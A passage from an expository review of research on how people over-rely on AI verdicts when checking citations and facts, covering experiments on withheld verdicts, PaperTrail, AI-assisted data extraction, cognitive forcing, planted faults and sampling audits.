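Practised raters without help reached 90.3%, half of the two-point gain. They might have scored higher with as many votes per sentence as in the first wave, since majority votes usually improve with more voters. The raters in the final wave had also probably had more practice than those in the repeat, some of it on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Practice therefore probably explains a good part of the gain to 91.3%, but the data are not enough to calculate its exact share. Jain and colleagues also name practice as a possible reason for the high figure.

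In the final wave, where the groups are more comparable, evidence added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences out of 1,918. The results for single raters are similar. Without help, they judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3% in the second wave. That is slightly more than the 73.3% that less practised raters had reached with evidence. With the full output, including the confidence score, accuracy dropped to 70.0%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

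People who can already find and judge evidence seem to gain little when a model does it for them. But they can still become less accurate when the model's output also includes a verdict.

### Withholding the verdict

If wrong verdicts do harm, a tool could withhold its verdict when the model's confidence is low and tell the reviewer why. Bondi, Koster and colleagues tested this in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) with 198 people, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The researchers used only photographs that were difficult for the model, chosen so that its prediction was wrong half the time.

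People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when a message told them only that the model had deferred. The researchers think the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's prediction without that message lowered accuracy by 8.7 points on photographs where the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points where it was right. The gain was smaller partly because people's own answers already tended to match the model's correct predictions.

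A withheld verdict can also mislead people. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. A model rated the likelihood of each cause. The tool hid some of these ratings, nearly all of them wrong, and instead showed a message that the model "defers to you". It still showed the ratings for the other causes.

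| What clinicians saw for these causes | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The model's rating, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the ratings eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. The clinicians had confirmed that the message did not mean the condition was absent, but some may still have read it that way, or focused more on the causes whose ratings they could see.

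A citation checker could create the same problem if it shows verdicts for most citations and "unsure" for a few. Reviewers might assume the "unsure" citations have no known fault and skip them, although these most need a human check. Bondi and colleagues' participants saw one photograph and one question at a time, so no other verdicts on the same item could distract them. A tool could imitate that by putting the unsure citations in a separate list that the reviewer has to work through.

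### Easy and difficult citations

The DeepMind study probably makes verdicts look worse than they would be across a whole manuscript. The researchers measured the harm on sentences chosen because the model was unsure about them, and about four in ten of those verdicts were wrong. Far fewer verdicts would be wrong in a batch of easy citations.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of cases that the model gets right. Using the second wave's figures, the overall accuracy of single raters would be:

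with evidence: 79.3 × q + 64 × (1 − q)

with evidence, explanation and verdict: 86 × q + 45 × (1 − q)

The two overall accuracies are equal when the model is right about 74% of the time. Above that, people who see the explanation and verdict are more accurate. The researchers found that on sentences where the model was more confident, people were more accurate with some of the fuller displays than with evidence alone. But the model alone was more accurate on those sentences than people with any kind of help.

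The calculation from the CSIRO results showed that people can be more accurate overall with one display and still correct fewer of the model's mistakes. At the rates above, people who see only the evidence would leave 36% of those mistakes uncorrected, compared with 55% for people who also see the explanation and verdict. People would probably do better on easy cases, so the numbers show only the direction of the effect. Wrong verdicts on easy citations do less harm in total because there are fewer of them, but each one may be just as persuasive.

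The study's published figures also count the model's approval of a false sentence and its rejection of a true one as equally bad, so they can't show whether explanations are more misleading in one case than in the other.

Most citations also have one reviewer rather than five or six. If single raters from the second wave had replaced the majority vote, routing would have given an overall accuracy of about 88.7% when raters had no help and 89.6% when they had evidence, compared with 87.7% for the model alone. These gains are small, and a tool would achieve them only if its confidence scores were as informative as those in this study.

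Checking a citation is in some ways easier than checking a sentence against the web, because the reviewer already knows which document to read and doesn't have to decide whether it is reliable. Evidence passages would mainly save the reviewer from searching that document, which many peer reviewers ask for help with. But raters who searched the web could find a second page that corrected a misleading quotation. In a support check, the correction may be in the same document, a few pages away from the passage on the screen.

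## Expert reviewers and checking in real work

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public who were recruited online and lost nothing if they were wrong. Peer reviewers and medical researchers know their field and have to answer for the result, which should make them more careful. But they are also short of time, and their knowledge can make a plausible claim seem not worth checking. A few studies have observed such experts at work.

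### How PaperTrail matches an answer to papers

Researchers at the University of Minnesota and NASA built *PaperTrail* to show which claims in a chatbot's answer have backing in a set of papers. It works in four steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Gemini 2.5 Pro reads each paper paragraph by paragraph and lists its claims. The software stores each claim with the sentences that most resemble it, plus the sentences on either side, as evidence.
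2. When a user asks a question, a model writes an answer from the full papers. A second model then splits the answer into claims and evidence.
3. The software finds the stored claims closest in meaning to the question. A model narrows these down and pairs them with equivalent claims in the answer.
4. The software compares the answer's evidence with the papers' evidence and flags anything that scores below 0.55 for similarity, where 1 is the maximum.

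The user can click a claim in the answer to see the matching claim and evidence from the paper. Teal cards show relevant claims that the answer included, and red cards show those it left out. The red cards could help the user notice missing qualifications, which tools tend to overlook when they search only for text resembling the claim.

The researchers tested the first step on biomedical abstracts, and the model found 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked. That test did not cover the pairing in the third step. Users also couldn't easily tell whether a flag meant the answer was wrong or the software had failed to store the relevant evidence.

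### Twenty-six researchers and two drafts about Mars

The participants were 26 NASA scientists and engineers who volunteered without pay. Most had 6 to 20 years of experience, and 21 used language models at least weekly. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the study's four papers on exploring and settling Mars. The participants were therefore experienced readers of technical work but not experts on these sources.

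Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that Gemini had written. The first compared the methods and findings of the four papers. The second defended one of the papers against likely criticism, as if the participant had written that paper. The suggested time was 20 minutes per draft. Participants used *PaperTrail* for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, in random order. The ordinary interface let them click a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source text.

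After each task, participants rated their trust in the model and their confidence in their edits and the final text. The researchers measured reliance by how little of the draft a participant changed:

reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

The formula ignores common words such as "the" but keeps "not". A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing that counts.

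| Average | Ordinary interface | *PaperTrail* |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Confidence in the result (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Clicks on claims and sources | 8.3 | 12.5 |

Only the drops in trust and usability were statistically significant. Participants trusted the model less with *PaperTrail* but still kept about three-quarters of the text the model wrote. However, reliance varied widely among participants, so a rough calculation suggests the study could have missed a real difference of 0.1 in either direction.

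### Why lower trust did not lead to more editing

The researchers argue that participants saw the need to check but lacked the time and mental energy. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This could explain why people edited little overall. It less convincingly explains why the results didn't differ between the interfaces, because both had the same time limit and almost identical workload ratings.

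*PaperTrail* may have taken up the time it was meant to help people use well. It took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, though prewritten questions had instant answers. Participants sent about four messages on average, so they would have waited about six minutes if all their questions were new. One participant found the screen cluttered on a small laptop, with nested windows that showed "only a line or two at a time". People might have done better after a few weeks of practice, but each had only one session.

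The crowded interface may also explain part of the drop in trust. With both interfaces, people who found the system harder to use also trusted the model less (correlations of 0.74 and 0.73). The questions were about the model alone, but the researchers acknowledge that participants may not have separated it from the interface.

Another problem is that *PaperTrail* annotated the chatbot's answers, not the draft that participants were editing. A red card showed only that an answer had left something out. To improve the draft, participants had to ask the right question, notice the problem in the answer and then work out whether the draft had the same problem.

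The amount of editing is also a weak sign of checking. Suppose 200 words in a draft count toward the reliance score, and one is wrong because it gives a Mars settlement a crew of 50 instead of the paper's 36. A participant who finds the right number in the paper and corrects the draft scores 0.995, while one who replaces half the words for style without opening a paper scores 0.5. One real participant made no edits but asked several questions to check the answers' accuracy. The researchers did not plant errors in the drafts or grade the final texts, so nobody knows how much editing the drafts needed.

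The researchers dropped 12 of the 38 participants, including some who spent under 10 minutes on each task without using the tools. These exclusions are reasonable in a test of an interface, but a study of over-reliance should include people who accept a draft without checking it.

The study shows that trust ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do, but it doesn't show that experts accept a model's errors. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the model more edited less, with a correlation of 0.57, but with *PaperTrail* the correlation was only 0.06.

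### Researchers checking answers for their own work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers do work they had already planned to do with a language model. The participants were PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in fields from law to data science. They worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions. They did not know the study was about checking. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

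How much people checked depended on the task. Those searching for literature mainly checked whether the suggested sources were relevant and credible, because they generally distrusted AI answers. Those asking questions about a topic tended to get their answer first and leave the sources for later. People who asked for a summary of a paper they knew checked the parts that seemed wrong, but they often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers unchecked because they were less able to notice errors in them.

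Six participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or other parts of their research. This saves time if most of the material goes unused, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. Six participants also noticed errors and let them pass. One saw that a summary named GPT-4 where the paper had used GPT-4V, and decided it didn't matter. The same person did check where the paper's data came from, because that was the purpose of the task.

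Nine of the 16 participants said they did not trust language models but used them anyway. One successful check could also lead a participant to stop checking. One participant, who had previously received inaccurate quotations, looked up one of several quotations in an answer and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant judged it correct and did not check the others, although software that searches for exact quotations would have rejected it.

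Participants checked in several ways:

- They opened links, or searched Google Scholar to see whether a paper existed.
- They judged a source by its journal, author or date.
- They searched the source for words from the answer. One participant found nothing for "mind perception theory" and had to shorten the search to "mind perception". For others the search failed because the model had rephrased the source.
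- They asked the model for better sources, or asked a second model the same question.

Opening the source and finding the relevant passage was the most direct way to check whether it supported the claim, but this took a lot of work, and the chatbots only occasionally showed where in a document to look.

Some errors got past people who were otherwise careful. One participant distrusted the chatbot connected to a research tool, but still rejected a paper because the tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. Others found sources that had relevant-sounding titles but, on closer reading, did not support what the answer implied. The study can't show how many errors went unnoticed, because nobody checked every answer against its sources. The think-aloud method also misses most quick decisions not to check, since people rarely mention them.

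### Verifying extracted data in systematic reviews

Medicine has the closest thing to routine citation checking with a model's help. A systematic review gathers the studies on a question, and its authors copy details such as patients' ages and outcomes from each paper into tables. A second person often verifies the entries. Verifying an entry resembles checking whether a source supports a claim, with the entry as the claim and the paper as the source.

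People make many mistakes when extracting data from studies, even without AI. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, cites error rates from earlier studies of 34% to 36% when one person works alone and 16% to 24% when a second person verifies the entries. If these figures are comparable, the second person removes roughly 30% to 55% of the errors, so experts verifying a colleague's work also miss many.

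Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, tested whether Claude could replace the person who first extracts the data. They ran the trial within six ongoing systematic reviews, with 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In one arm, Claude extracted the data and a human verified it. In the other, people did both. Other researchers judged the results without knowing which arm they came from. The table combines the trial's published results with figures from Gartlehner's slides.

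| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculations | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Fabricated data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The assisted process was about a third faster and slightly more accurate. The time saved varied between reviews, and the review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery took longer with Claude (85 minutes compared with 60).

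The row for fabricated data is the most relevant to over-reliance. About 75 fabricated entries remained in the assisted arm, compared with about 47 in the other. The difference is small, but a human was supposed to have checked each of those 75 against the paper. The figures describe only the finished tables, so they don't show what share of Claude's errors the humans caught.

Both error rates may also be slightly too low, because the judges consulted the papers only where the two arms disagreed. The arms agreed on 77.2% of items, and the judges would have missed any wrong value that both arms gave.

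Gartlehner and colleagues measured time, agreement and errors, but not how often the verifiers opened the papers. The verifiers probably did open them, because approving a table without reading it would take less time than they spent. The studies averaged 148 entries each, so 84 minutes allows about half a minute per entry.

### Smaller trials of assisted extraction

Other, much smaller trials of data extraction had similar results. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (2025) reports a pilot in which two medical researchers did 360 extractions each, half of them with suggestions from a model called LEADS. Their accuracy was 85% with the suggestions and 80% without, and they took 83 seconds per item instead of 114. They said the suggestions needed verification but helped them find the right place in the paper, so they evidently used the source at least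 some of the time. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (2025) also had two participants, who each corrected a model's extractions for five studies and did five by hand, and did better with the model.

In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (2026), people took 27.5 minutes to extract data with a model and 34.5 minutes without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Every extracted value was right in both conditions, but 20 values are too few to show whether people would catch a model's errors.

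When a model extracts the data, the human check can take up most of the total time. In *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, the model alone took 4.5 minutes per article, the model with human verification took 64.5, and people working without it took about 240. A team could save another hour per article by skipping the check, and because the model's precision was 98.2%, it might rarely notice the resulting errors. The check was much shorter in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025), where extraction and human review together took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than extraction by hand.

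Automated extraction saved less time before language models. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* (2021) tested an older program, ExaCT. Correcting its output took a median of 13.8 minutes per study, compared with 16.4 for extraction by hand. Verifying a colleague's extraction took 8.0 minutes, presumably because it needed fewer corrections.

In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026), reviewers of patient records who started from a model's output were faster than those who worked by hand, and at least as accurate. The gain in accuracy was clearest for details that are easy to overlook, such as a family history of cancer. The researchers think that a person searching many notes alone may stop at the first plausible value or miss a mention.

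These results are more encouraging than the experiments with online participants, but they may not apply to citation checking. In the extraction trials, people had to verify the model's output, whereas a reviewer using a citation checker can move on when it reports no problem. Many extracted items are short facts, and in the CSIRO experiment explanations did little harm to people's accuracy on short facts. In an example on Gartlehner's slides, Claude listed values without arguing for them, and explained how it had calculated one only when asked. A citation checker that gives a persuasive explanation with its verdict could affect the same experts differently.

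### Easier reviewing, and how often professionals open sources

Fang and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which using ChatGPT lowered peer reviewers' mental load but did not significantly reduce their reviewing time or improve their reviews. This is a reason not to treat reduced effort as evidence of time saved. The experiment concerned reviewing in general, so it can't show whether reviewers checked citations differently.

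No published study seems to have logged how often professionals open the cited source when they use a citation checker. Visani Scozzi and colleagues watched researchers open sources but did not report a rate, and the click counts for *PaperTrail* cover claims and source cards, not the papers themselves. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that 80% of authors did not read the full text of the papers they cited, but that estimate does not cover reviewers. Reviewers' own reports, in surveys or after trying RefVerifier, cannot replace a log of how often they open sources.

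The best data on link clicks come from paid participants, and in the experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, most of them never opened a link. Collecting the same data from professionals should not be difficult. RefVerifier, for example, displays the cited paper in its own window, so it could record each time a reviewer opens a paper, although it would miss papers that reviewers read elsewhere.

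## Ways to keep reviewers reading the source

A reviewer who accepts a verdict without reading the source may have stopped paying attention or decided that reading isn't worth the time. Researchers have proposed both explanations for over-reliance, and the two lead to different remedies.

### Two accounts of why people stop checking

The older explanation is automation bias, in which people rely on an aid that is usually right instead of monitoring for themselves. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI systems that look for security holes in software, distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. In citation checking, a reviewer makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong "supported" verdict, and an error of omission by overlooking an unflagged fault because the tool displays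 only flags.

In the best-known experiment, published in 1999, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave people a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid did worse at monitoring because they missed events that it failed to announce. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites this work to support the point that automation may change the type of error instead of reducing errors overall. If automation bias is the main cause, the remedy is to keep reviewers alert, either by making them think before they see the advice or by exposing them to faults more often.

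The other account treats over-reliance as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain by being right. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

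In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the hardest mazes, which took a lot of work to solve without help, it reduced over-reliance. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not help, presumably because following them took too much effort. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong exit. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for a correct maze was 50 cents instead of one cent.

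On this account, skipping the source can be reasonable. In the earlier example, where 4% of citations are faulty and 12 of 828 clean verdicts are wrong, a reviewer would have to read about 69 approved sources to find one fault, which would take nearly six hours at five minutes each. The remedy is to reduce the effort of checking or increase the consequences of mistakes for the reviewer.

A systematic review of clinical decision aids, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, found that people's reliance on advice depends on both how it is presented and how hard it is to verify. But little of the evidence for specific remedies comes from citation checking. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that the few studies of reliance on language models mostly ask people to judge whether statements are true or false.

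### Judging before the verdict appears

A tool can require reviewers to record their own judgement before it shows the verdict. If the two disagree, the reviewer has a reason to look again. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people so that they think before accepting an answer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was right for 75% of the meals. In one forcing design, people decided first and could then revise their answer. In another they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The main results pool the three designs.

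| | No AI | Explained suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter but did not improve overall accuracy, and on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than people with no AI. The table implies that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions the AI got right, so people also rejected more good advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise describe the result as less reliance on both wrong and right suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that judging first works better than a delay.

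Buçinca and colleagues also divided participants by how much they enjoy demanding mental work. Among those who enjoy it more, the share choosing the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the others it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, but only the first group improved significantly on the complete answer, which included the replacement.

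The people who benefited most from forcing also liked it less. Their average ratings fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5 for trust in the AI, and from 3.75 to 3.44 for willingness to use the system often. The other group's ratings hardly changed. The drops are modest, but Wikipedia volunteers can switch off a tool that annoys them.

Newer tests with language models are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people plans and drafts written by GPT-4o, some with deliberate errors. Before judging them, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some about both. None of these groups accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than people who got no questions. The questions about assumptions outperformed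 only the what-if questions, which participants found more helpful.

In the raw results, the group given questions about assumptions was the most accurate, but a further analysis in the same paper links those questions to lower accuracy than no questions. The analysis also reverses the raw result for drafts with and without errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Whether or not they did, the experiment gives little support for adding such questions to a citation checker.

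*From Text to Trust* (2025) similarly found that people who received a language model's analyses along with an AI's recommendation were no more accurate than people who did not, whether the analyses appeared together or one after another. By contrast, *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier work in which questions that made people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims.

Asking reviewers to judge a citation before seeing the model's verdict works only if they base that judgement on the source. Otherwise, a reviewer could mark a claim "supported" because it sounds plausible, then defend that answer when the model correctly flags the citation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gives some reason for concern. In 206 cases where people's first answers to reasoning puzzles differed from the AI's, people were less likely to switch when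 they were more confident in their first answer (odds ratio 0.58), after controlling for whether the AI was right. The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people.

Language models have the same problem when they act as judges. Gozel had a model solve programming tasks itself before assessing other solutions. On one task, it then rejected all the faulty solutions it had previously approved. On another, its own solution was wrong, and it approved more faulty solutions than before. A reviewer working outside their field may be misled by their own misreading of a source in a similar way.

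Judging first is also slow, because the reviewer has to read every source before getting any help. It suits only the few citations that a paper depends on, since using it for all of them would remove most of the reason for having a tool.

### Making the source cheaper to check

Reading a source will always take more effort than glancing at the word "supported", but a tool can reduce that effort by opening the source at the relevant passage. The experiments with evidence passages showed that this can save time without the harm that explanations cause.

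The maze results suggest also marking where the model's answer goes wrong. The blue route worked because anyone could see that it passed through a wall. Ordinary software can do something similar for some citation errors by highlighting a number in the claim that appears nowhere in the source, or a quotation from the model that doesn't match the text. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* proposes highlighting inconsistencies within a model's answer.

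This method can't mark a fault that the software doesn't detect. In the mazes, the explanation always revealed the AI's mistake, but an explanation of a citation can be fluent, consistent and wrong. A claim about opioids can leave out that the patients were in hospital even if every number and quotation is correct. A reviewer who gets used to the highlights might also take their absence as a sign that the citation is sound.

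Besides reducing the effort of checking, another remedy is to increase its benefit, but the evidence for this conflicts. Bonuses reduced over-reliance in the maze tasks, but in the DeepMind fact-checking study, raters with a bonus still followed the model's wrong verdicts. This is probably because effort was enough to reveal a mistake in a maze, while a misleading argument about a factual claim can convince even a careful reader.

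### Withholding the verdict until the reviewer opens the passage

A weaker form of judging first hides the verdict until the reviewer opens the evidence. Reviewers don't have to commit to an answer, so this takes less time and may annoy them less. It also prevents them from accepting a verdict without opening the evidence.

No published experiment seems to have tested this on citations. The nearest evidence comes from the meal experiment, where people had to click or wait for the AI's suggestion, but neither design made them look at anything new. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes a different approach, in which the model gives reasons for an answer without stating it. A citation checker could do the same, but reasons for a wrong verdict may mislead people even if the verdict itself is withheld.

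Reviewers can also open a passage without reading it, and a busy reviewer will soon learn to click and move on. Experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among similar objects, show that it is hard to make people look carefully. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to help people find rare targets, including making them wait before answering and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the screen they had not yet examined.

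In one experiment, students searched for the letters T and O among 24 similar letters. Without any intervention, they missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at 17.8% of the targets, and they looked directly at about another 14% without reporting them. Reading a source is a different task, but a reviewer can likewise have the right page open and overlook a missing qualification.

### Planting faulty citations

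If reviewers stop reading sources because they rarely find errors, a tool can insert citations known to be faulty, mark them as correct and record whether the reviewer notices. The results show how well the reviewer is checking, and the planted errors may also keep the reviewer alert.

Airports already test screeners with planted images of threats. Fewer than 1% of bags contain a real threat, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), and people often miss rare targets. In one simulated baggage task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made people four times as likely to miss a target. Many countries therefore require threat image projection, which adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs to images of real luggage. Screeners get immediate feedback, and under EU rules those who miss too many of the added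 images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the planted images. That figure may overstate how well they would detect real threats, because some of the planted images looked fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects added to loose items in a tray and 8% for objects added to bags.

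The study did not test whether planted images help screeners find real threats. The better evidence on that, from laboratories, is mixed. Becker and colleagues planted 50 extra targets among 150 ordinary searches. In the experiment with 24 letters, the share of ordinary targets that students found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. They concluded that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

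When every planted target was a T, students became better at finding other Ts but no better at finding Os. A citation checker that planted only wrong numbers might therefore train reviewers to look for wrong numbers without helping them notice over-generalised claims.

In other experiments, planting targets mainly made people more willing to report one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared the normal Australian practice, in which two people read each scan, with a single person reading scans that included many planted targets. Volunteers looked for simulated tumours, which appeared in 4% of the ordinary images. Planting raised the share of images with a tumour to 44%. The volunteers then found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from harmless spots was about the same. The researchers recommended against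 a clinical trial.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found the same trade-off among 290 people who labelled blood cells on a commercial platform. A third of the images they saw had known answers, and people received feedback on those. In the other images, 20% of the cells were abnormal. When the share of abnormal cells in the feedback images was 50% instead of 20%, people missed fewer abnormal cells in the other images but mistook more normal cells for abnormal ones.

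This trade-off may be acceptable for citations, because someone usually rechecks a citation that was wrongly doubted. But too many unfounded complaints would waste authors' time and make them take the real ones less seriously.

The extra reading time is a larger drawback. In the 4% example, about 1.4% of clean verdicts are wrong. To raise that share to 10%, a tool would have to plant about 79 faulty citations among the 828 with clean verdicts. At five minutes each, a reviewer who opened all the planted citations would spend more than six extra hours reading. A tool could plant fewer and still measure the reviewer's attention, but only roughly. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

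Good planted faults are also hard to write. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to plant 100 errors in psychology papers, ten in each. The first set was so easy that AI models found nearly all of them, and making the errors harder to find required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Planted citation faults would probably also require deletions, such as removing "in hospital patients" from a claim. The tool must then restore every altered claim before anyone publishes the text.

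### Reading a random sample of clean verdicts

Planted faults test whether reviewers catch errors. To measure how often the tool misses faults, someone reads the sources for a random sample of the citations it passed and counts the faults.

Suppose a reviewer reads the sources for 60 randomly chosen clean verdicts and finds no faults. If the true share of wrong clean verdicts is q, the chance of this result is:

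(1 − q)<sup>60</sup>

The upper 95% bound is the value of q that makes this chance equal to 5%. Solving for q gives 1 − 0.05<sup>1/60</sup>, or 4.9%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3:

upper bound ≈ 3 / n = 3 / 60 = 5%

If a reviewer reads the sources behind 60 clean verdicts and finds no fault, they can be fairly confident that no more than about one in 20 clean verdicts is wrong. This bound is loose. In a batch of 828 clean verdicts, 5% would be about 41 faults, while the 4% example has only 12. Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 readings without a fault, and a single fault among the 60 would raise it to nearly 8%.

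A sample of 60 is better at revealing a bad batch than at proving that a batch is good. If 1.4% of clean verdicts are wrong, the reviewer has a 42% chance of finding no errors in the sample. At the average error rate of medical journals, the same tool would get 6.7% of its clean verdicts wrong, and that chance would be under 2%.

The bound also depends on the reader noticing every fault. If readers notice only 80% of them, the upper bound rises from 5% to about 6%. A reader who knows that the tool approved every citation in the sample may notice even fewer, so mixing in some flagged citations and hiding all the verdicts would help.

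This method suits organisations better than individual reviewers. RefVerifier found about 60 claims in a typical manuscript, so a reviewer who wanted a sample of 60 would have to check the whole paper. A conference or the Wikimedia Foundation could instead draw the sample from thousands of checks. The result would be an average, which could hide a high error rate in one field or for one type of claim.

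A sample of 60 of the 828 verdicts covers only 7% of them, so sampling alone corrects few faults. Reviewing more of the unflagged cases can also protect against a weak tool. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in the main US food-aid programme. When the AI's detection rate for detectable errors rose from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target rose from 17 to 21 if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and from 25 to 27 if they also did some ordinary review of unflagged cases. The combined approach did better throughout and depended less on the AI, but these results come from a model, not from real offices.

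Reviewers might also be more careful if they know that an auditor may read the same source after them. In one of the visual search experiments that Becker and colleagues review, people found more targets overall while being recorded on video, but they were still worse at finding rare targets than common ones.

### Letting the model answer "cannot tell"

The measures so far try to change how reviewers respond when a model wrongly approves a citation. A tool can also reduce these errors by letting the model answer "cannot tell" when the text doesn't settle whether the source supports the claim. The reviewer then has no verdict to accept and has to open the source or leave the citation unchecked.

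This helps only if the model can identify which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong. Suppose it replaces 100 of the 828 clean verdicts with "cannot tell". If it picks them at random, they will include one or two of the 12 faults. If it picks well, they might include six, and a reviewer who read all 100 sources would find about one fault per 17 sources, compared with one per 69 among the original clean verdicts. The other six faults would still have clean verdicts. In Verma's legal tests, GPT-5 confidently approved wrong pages, which suggests that confident mistakes of this kind are common.

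No published test seems to have measured what reviewers do when a citation checker abstains. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answer when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure". Lower reliance is useful if reviewers then read the source, but they may reject correct answers. They could also take a missing verdict to mean that nothing is wrong, as some clinicians may have done with the hidden ratings.

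When a citation checker returns "cannot tell", it should keep the citation on the reviewer's list until someone has read the source. It should list these citations separately from those whose sources it couldn't fetch.

Too many abstentions would bring back the problem the tool was meant to solve. If the model abstained on half of a paper's 60 claims, the reviewer would have 30 sources to read as well as the flagged ones. Reviewers are already short of time and would probably leave many of those 30 unread.
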